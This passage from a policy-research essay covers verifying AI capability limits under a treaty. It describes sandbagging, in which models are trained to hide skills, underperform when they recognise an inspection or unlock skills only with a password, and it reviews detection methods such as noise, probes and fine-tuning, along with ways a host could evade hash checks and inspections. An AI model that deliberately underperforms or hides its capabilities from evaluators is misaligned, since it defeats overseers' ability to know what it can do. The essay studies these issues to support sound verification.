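Methods for detecting sandbagging, rather than removing it, have had mixed results. Adding random noise to the weights can disrupt sandbagging and briefly raise the score. This exposed the models that Jang and colleagues made. In the UK contest, the best score with noise was on average 9% higher than normal on tasks where a model sandbagged, but also 4% higher on the other tasks. Noise did not work on the resistant model.

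Probes carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another and behave differently in different models, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a check that caught a fixed model did little better than guessing once the developer had adapted to it, and that probes flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models. Asking the model directly is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary public model with 70 billion weights gave falsely incriminating answers to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and one with 8 billion weights gave them to 6.

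All of these models are far smaller than A's, and researchers trained them to hide particular skills. They are therefore poor evidence of how often models sandbag without being trained to. That limitation matters less for a treaty, because a host that wanted to cheat would also deliberately train its model to hide skills.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

A model can also behave normally until it recognises an inspection. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 413 conversations and coding sessions from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random sample from a test as more test-like than a random sample from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer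 did better than its predecessors.

Models' answers seldom show that they have recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) identified test prompts, with some errors, from the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. Such signs are more common in the answers of some leading models. The paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one of these models for misalignment because its answers so often stated that it was being tested.

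A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not their output states that they are being tested, and by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that models react more to safety tests than to capability tests, which is mildly reassuring for testing a capability limit.

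But these findings concern models that nobody trained to cheat, and A could train its model to connect the two. The model could easily recognize an inspection that always used the same kind of task in the same format. B could make its tasks look like A's ordinary work, but it would need to know what that work looks like, which A may regard as secret.

### What an inspector would need permission to do

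The experiments suggest that B should ask for much more than a chance to put questions to the model:

| Method | What A has to allow | Record on models trained to hide a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the answers | Text output | Worked on simple cases, failed against Cedar |
| Reading the reasoning | The model's unedited notes | Would have exposed the model that resisted everything else |
| Probing internal activity | Access to the model's internals | Some correct signals, many false alarms |
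| Adding noise | Changes to a copy of the weights | Worked once, gave a weak signal once, failed once |
| Reinforcement learning | Further training, with automatic scoring | Recovered some models, failed on others |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | Further training, on solutions B supplies | Recovered most or all of the skill in three studies |

Fine-tuning on correct solutions has the best record, so permission to train the model is the most important item on the list. Tlaie and Farrell use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying its weights. An enclave could in principle provide this, but in the pilots so far evaluators only sent prompts or recorded internal activity. Training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the program would have to check the hash before training a copy. It would then have to test the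 copy and erase it, because successful training may make the copy more capable than anything the treaty permits.

Computing power would not be the main obstacle. Suppose B has 100 correct solutions of 20,000 tokens each and trains A's trillion-weight model on them ten times. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, this takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A hundred chips like those in A's data centre would need less than an hour. Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model has to write the attempts itself. With 100,000 attempts of the same length, it would take at least four or five days on those chips. Both training runs would stay under the limit of 10^23 operations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would set for further training.

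The correct solutions are harder to get. In the UK contest, they came from a stronger AI model. If A's model is one of the best in the world, B may have no stronger model to supply them, and B's experts may be unable to solve the hardest tasks. For dangerous skills, a correct solution is also a working recipe, which B would have to write down and bring into A's building. However, Jang and colleagues got good results with correct answers from a smaller model, so B might be able to use tasks that its own models sometimes solve.

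Testing would also take a lot of staff time. The UK testers missed Oak because 80 hours were not enough to try the right method on every task. B would have to vary the amount of training as well, since too little or too much can hide the skill. Each additional form of access puts more of A's secrets at risk.

### When a weaker bound may be enough

No permitted method would give B a guaranteed upper bound on the model's capabilities. As in the test-ban talks of 1963, the two governments would have to agree on how much uncertainty they could accept. B could combine an imperfect capability test with other precautions.

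The simplest of these is a safety margin, which sets the highest passing score well below the level the treaty's drafters fear. In the invented example, better elicitation raised the score from 60 tasks to 130, a factor of about 2.2. If B expected the same gap in other models, it could require a success rate of no more than about 9% with plain prompts, so that a model would stay under 20% even with the best elicitation. To allow for chance as well, B would pass a model only if it solved 33 tasks or fewer.

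This is a serious drawback for A, because a model that could never solve more than 80 tasks under any conditions might still fail the plain test, and A would have to give it up. B could reduce the margin by putting more effort into elicitation, so A would have a reason to help with that. Companies and institutes could estimate the usual gap from models whose owners have no reason to hide anything.

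A margin does not help against sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose can score as low as its developer likes. The resistant model in the table above reported none of the hard flaws when asked, so multiplying its score by any margin would still give zero, not 71%.

Repeating the test at random times with new tasks makes some kinds of cheating riskier. If a model has a 90% chance of recognising each inspection and underperforms only when it does, it has a 35% chance of getting through ten inspections undetected and a 4% chance of getting through thirty. These figures assume that its chance of recognising each inspection is independent of the others. If it recognises the enclave itself, or performs below its ability until someone enters a password, it will score low however many times the test is repeated.

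But a hidden skill is of little use to A unless someone knows how to unlock it and the unlocked model does some work. B can therefore look outside the test for staff who know how to unlock the skill and for evidence of that work. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, with strong precedent, and think they can cover claims about how a developer works as well as what it has built. The training processes that Brundage and colleagues would open to auditors might also expose A.

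Evidence could also come from the model's use in the world. If A's model fails every hacking task in the enclave while A's security services suddenly become much better at breaking into networks, B has reason to doubt the test. This evidence is indirect, since A's hackers might have another model or might just have improved. It would also arrive only after A had begun to benefit.

Several weak checks can still add up. Suppose the test has a 40% chance of exposing a hidden skill, whistleblowers 30% and intelligence 30%, and that they fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

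$$1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.71$$

The three percentages are guesses, and nobody has measured them for a real state. They may not be independent, since a government that is good at keeping its staff quiet is probably also good at hiding what its models do. Whether 71% is enough depends on what B stands to lose. If the treaty is meant to slow a race, a host that expects to be caught seven times in ten may well comply. If one hidden model could give A a decisive military advantage, B would be unwise to accept a three in ten chance of missing it.

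## How long a verdict lasts when models change

Suppose State B accepts the doubts that remain, and State A's model passes in January. With the best prompts and tools B's testers can find, it solves 75 of the 500 tasks, or 15%, which is below the limit of 20%. That result covers one model file, run with the tools available that month, and A will keep improving both. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can be accurate when made but misleading within days or weeks.

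### Changes with a new hash and changes without one

The model's file changes whenever A compresses the model or trains it further, whether by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A can also improve the model's performance without changing the file, by writing better prompts, connecting the model to new tools, letting it reason for longer before it answers, or running many copies on one problem.

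| What A does | Hash of the weights | Likely effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the last digit of one weight | New | None |
| Compresses each weight from 8 bits to 4 | New | Usually a small loss |
| Trains the model to be more polite | New | Little or none |
| Trains the model on solved hacking problems | New | Possibly a large gain |
| Gives it a web browser and better prompts | Same | Possibly a large gain |
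| Allows ten times as much computation per answer | Same | Possibly a large gain |
| Runs 100 copies on one problem | Same | Possibly a large gain |

A hash check flags the first four changes and misses the last three. Of the four it flags, only one should worry B.

The last row can matter a great deal when a computer can check answers, for example by testing whether a program runs. If one copy solves a hard problem 3% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 copies solves it is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. Real copies share weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower, but the formula also ignores that copies can divide the work between them.

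Hashing the code along with the weights, as Scher and Thiergart propose, would catch some of these changes. It would detect a new limit on reasoning time if that limit is part of the program that runs the model, but it would miss a separate program on another machine that sends the model 100 requests and keeps the best answer. It would also flag every bug fix.

### How much a model gains after pretraining

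Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed what they call post-training enhancements. They sorted these into five types:

- tool use
- prompting methods
- scaffolding, which is software that guides a model through a task in steps
- solution selection, which means generating several answers and choosing one
- data generation, which means producing examples for further training

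Prompting, scaffolding and solution selection can all work on an unchanged file.

The enhancements help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit. They asked how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. If $S(C)$ is the score of a model trained with $C$ operations, and an enhancement lifts that score to $S(C')$, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

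"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reports that most of the post-training enhancements it surveyed raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a model trained at the limit of 10^24 operations could, with one such enhancement, perform on some benchmark like a model trained with five times as much computation.

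The fine-tuning behind these gains typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A's trillion-weight model took about 174 days to train, so 1% is less than two days on the same chips. A could fit that between almost any two inspections.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains by comparing published results on particular benchmarks, and ran no experiments. B cannot multiply the gains together, since two enhancements may fix the same weakness. The survey also predates models that reason at length before they answer. Later evidence suggests that the gains have stayed large. When Anthropic's Jared Kaplan compared OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss, the newer ones scored much higher on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's capability index. That improvement combines further training with longer reasoning, so B cannot tell how much of it would have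 come without a new hash. But once a developer has trained a model to reason at length, the developer can improve its performance further by having it generate longer answers, which does not change the hash.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving.

### Existing rules for testing again

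The most detailed public rules on when to repeat an assessment are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to send the EU's AI Office a report on why a model's risks are acceptable, and to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds.

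The code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to additional tools and more computation per answer. They also include serious incidents and better testing methods, so a report can go out of date even if the model has not changed. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the new version on the market.

A developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update in three cases: nothing relevant has changed, it will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe or safer, a model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on quick benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error, and have no known difference that would materially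 raise the risk. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most full evaluations.

OpenAI's framework repeats the six-month rule in slightly looser words. The EU text waives the update only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to things like tools have not changed, while OpenAI waives it if capabilities have not "materially" changed. A treaty's drafters would need to settle such wording in advance, because a host that wants to avoid a test will interpret vague terms in its own favour.

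Anthropic's 2023 policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required a test after every fourfold rise in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods) and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 the company lengthened the three months to six. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that its latest tests had finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation, and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. Some of those tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and taking the best. This is one company's account of its own lapses, but it is direct evidence that frequent testing can make each test worse.

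Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets no fixed interval. Google checks for a material change in capability after each round of later training, and repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine its earlier conclusion about risk.

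| Rule | Regular interval | What prompts an earlier check |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, 2025 | 6 months, for a developer's most capable models | Material change in training, tools, computation per answer or use; incidents; better tests |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 3 months | Fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 6 months of accumulated later improvements | Fourfold rise in effective compute |
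| Anthropic, July 2026 | 3–6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Decision every 6 months on whether to update | Material change in capability; greater risk from use; serious incident |
| Google, April 2026 | None stated | Material gain in capability that could undermine the earlier conclusion |

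A treaty could usefully borrow its list of triggers from these rules, but they all let the developer decide whether a trigger has occurred. State A would have a strong incentive to call a change immaterial. Several also take effect when a company releases a model to the public, while a state might use its strongest model only inside its own agencies. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models comes closest to what State B needs, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself reaches a conclusion about the risk.

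### A new test for every new hash

Under the simplest rule, A would need a new verdict before using any file with a new hash. This would remove A's discretion, and B would never have to argue about whether a change was material.

The testing workload depends on how often A updates its model. If A produces a new version every two weeks and each test takes 20 business days, a year's 26 versions need 520 business days of testing. A year has about 250, so B would need more than two inspection teams working full time on a single model. The delay would also hurt A, which would have two newer versions waiting by the time B approved one.

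Training also produces a new file at every step, so the rule could cover only versions that A uses. A and B would have to agree on what "use" means, because a half-trained model that writes code for A's researchers is already doing valuable work. Even then, the rule would not cover new tools, longer reasoning or more copies.

### Fixed intervals and a margin for expected gains

Tests on a fixed schedule catch both kinds of change, because B's testers bring the newest tools and prompts each time. But if the tests are six months apart, A could cross the limit the day after one test and stay above it until the next.

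B can allow for this by requiring a score some way below the limit. This margin is separate from the allowances for chance and for weak elicitation on the day of the test. If the margin is $m$ percentage points and the model gains $g$ points a month, the verdict lasts

$$T = \frac{m}{g}$$

months. A's model scored 15% in January, which leaves five points below the limit. If new tools add one point a month, the margin lasts five months and runs out in June. The test itself takes about a month, so if B freezes the model and tools at the start, only four months remain when it announces the result.

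The same formula shows how low a score B must demand if it wants to come back every six months:

| Gain from new tools per month | How long a 5-point margin lasts | Margin needed for 6 months | Highest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10 months | 3 points | 17% (85 tasks) |
| 1 point | 5 months | 6 points | 14% (70 tasks) |
| 2 points | 2.5 months | 12 points | 8% (40 tasks) |

At a rate of one point a month, A's model would fail in January even though it was five points under the limit. If the next test also takes a month, the verdict has to cover seven months, and the highest passing score falls to 13%.

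Gains are rarely this steady. One new tool might add four points in a week. Gains might also speed up. If the model gains 1 point in the first month, 1.5 in the second, 2 in the third and 2.5 in the fourth, a five-point margin runs out early in the fourth month.

So B needs an estimate of $g$. Its testers could get one by running the same few open-weight models on similar tasks each month with the newest tools. Since the weights are fixed, any rise in the scores would come from the tools. The estimate would not cover tools that A had built in secret, and A's model might benefit more from a given tool than a weaker public model does.

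Companies have found such forecasts difficult. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer, with tests that would give warning while a dangerous level was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. It conceded in 2024 that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and it relied on rough predictions instead. Google sets alert thresholds meant to detect when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. A treaty could similarly shorten the interval automatically when $g$ rises on the public models, so that the two governments would not have to renegotiate it each time.

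The drafters could keep verdicts from expiring by applying the limit only to what a model can do with the tools that existed on the day of the test. A model that passed would then comply for as long as it stayed unchanged, but the danger the limit was meant to contain would keep growing as new tools let the model do more.

### A log that records how far a model has changed

A and B could save full tests for large changes if B had a reliable record of the small ones. The EU code requires a changelog with each updated report, and Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces a further rule that developers keep old versions of a model's documentation until ten years after its release. The developer writes these records, so B would want a version that A could not falsify. The signed version history that Scher and Thiergart suggest could work like this:

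1. After a full test, the log opens with the hash of the file that passed.
2. Whenever A trains or compresses the model, attested hardware records the hashes of the old file, the new file and the program that made the change, together with the number of operations.
3. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A regularly sends B the latest hash, so A cannot later rewrite an old entry without B noticing the mismatch.
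4. When the operations since the last full test exceed an agreed total, A has to submit the model for another one.

B would learn how often and how heavily A trains its model, but not what A trains it to do. The running total stops A from splitting one large change into 50 small ones.

Choosing the total is difficult. The draft treaty allows up to 10^23 operations of further training, which A's data centre could complete in about seven hours. But the data centre could train a model on 100 correct solutions in only about 30 seconds, and this kind of training brought out hidden skills in experiments. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover nearly all other training.

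Measuring how far the weights have moved would not show whether a verdict still holds. Compression changes almost every weight a little and usually makes the model slightly worse, while a much smaller change in the right direction can unlock a skill. The log can bound how much A has altered the model, but no one knows how to turn that into a bound on how much capability the model has gained.

It could still help B decide how thoroughly to test each version. For small changes, B could borrow the EU's rule on similar models and run the 500 tasks automatically in the enclave, without weeks of expert elicitation. If only two of A's 26 versions a year needed a full test, full testing would take 40 business days instead of 520.

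B should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test, not with the version just before it. A gain of one percentage point is only five tasks, which B could easily attribute to chance, but ten such gains would take the model from 15% to 25%. The EU code has a similar safeguard. A reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the code came out. However, the code's quick benchmarks rely on the developer being honest. If A trained a new version to hide a skill, the automatic run would show no gain.

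### Machines that run only the tested version

Another option is to make sure that A uses only the approved file. Every machine that runs the model would sign its answers with the hash, and B would check a sample of the signatures.

Researchers and engineers at a May 2026 workshop discussed how to prove which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account, reports that this seems feasible with current methods and has commercial uses, since companies want to know whether an insider has tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties each answer to a particular set of weights.

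The organisers also warn that current enclaves are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A's model is somewhat smaller, at one terabyte. Other methods may help with larger models. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that re-runs a model's answers and allows for small differences between runs. Bing-Jyue Chen said that mathematical proofs of a model's computation have become much faster over two years, so it is plausible that leading models could produce them in real time within some years.

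Attested machines would detect a substituted model sooner than a test every six months would. They could also expose some changes that do not alter the weights, because the approved code can set limits. For example, the code might cap output at 20,000 tokens per request or block connections to tools that are not on an agreed list.

A could get around a limit on each request by sending ten requests and combining the answers on an ordinary computer. To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit the model's total use. Scher and Thiergart consider it hard to monitor everything a model does, because the inspector has to know about every copy. They find it promising to secure a data centre so tightly that the weights cannot leave, and then watch it closely. They also expect agreements may one day need to cover later training and everyday use as well as pretraining.

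A strict rule would delay urgent repairs. If A found that outsiders could trick its model into revealing state secrets, it would want to install a corrected version that day, not four weeks later. Under the EU code, a developer may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. B would not presume good faith, but it could allow A to install a repair at once if the log showed very little training, A kept the old file for comparison, and B could test the new version within a few weeks. A might abuse this a few times a year, so the treaty would need to cap the number of repairs.

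Brundage and colleagues would combine several of these approaches. Auditors would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as a company's governance, review major changes when they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when one of them fails. B's January verdict might then hold for four months, provided that A ran the model on attested machines, used only the listed tools, and did no more than an agreed amount of further training. If A broke any condition, the verdict would lapse without B having to prove that the model had become more capable.

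### Secret tasks also age

Frequent testing keeps the verdict on the model current, but each test could expose B's 500 tasks to A and make them less useful for later tests. If the chance of exposure is 5% per test, the chance that A has seen the tasks after a year is about 10% with two tests and 74% with 26.

Tasks can also go stale without a leak. Suppose one task requires the model to exploit a flaw in a widely used program. A year later, the program's maker discovers the flaw, repairs it and publishes the details. A's next model is trained on those details and solves the task by recalling them. Its score rises although it has become no better at finding flaws, so an honest host could fail the test.

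B could replace part of the suite for each test. If it writes 100 new tasks per test and each task takes two days, two tests a year would take 400 working days, which is the full-time work of fewer than two people. Running 26 tests a year would take about 21 full-time people.

The new tasks would also help B detect a leak. Leaked questions usually raise a model's score on a benchmark, but under a capability limit they would show up as suspiciously poor results, because A has reason to keep the score low. If the model solves 40 of the 400 old tasks (10%) and 22 of the 100 new ones (22%), B has reason to suspect that A knows the old ones, since chance would rarely produce such a gap. The new tasks might be easier, but B can check that by giving both sets to its own models. If those models do equally well on both, B should discard the old tasks and treat its earlier verdicts as doubtful, because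 it cannot tell when A first saw them.
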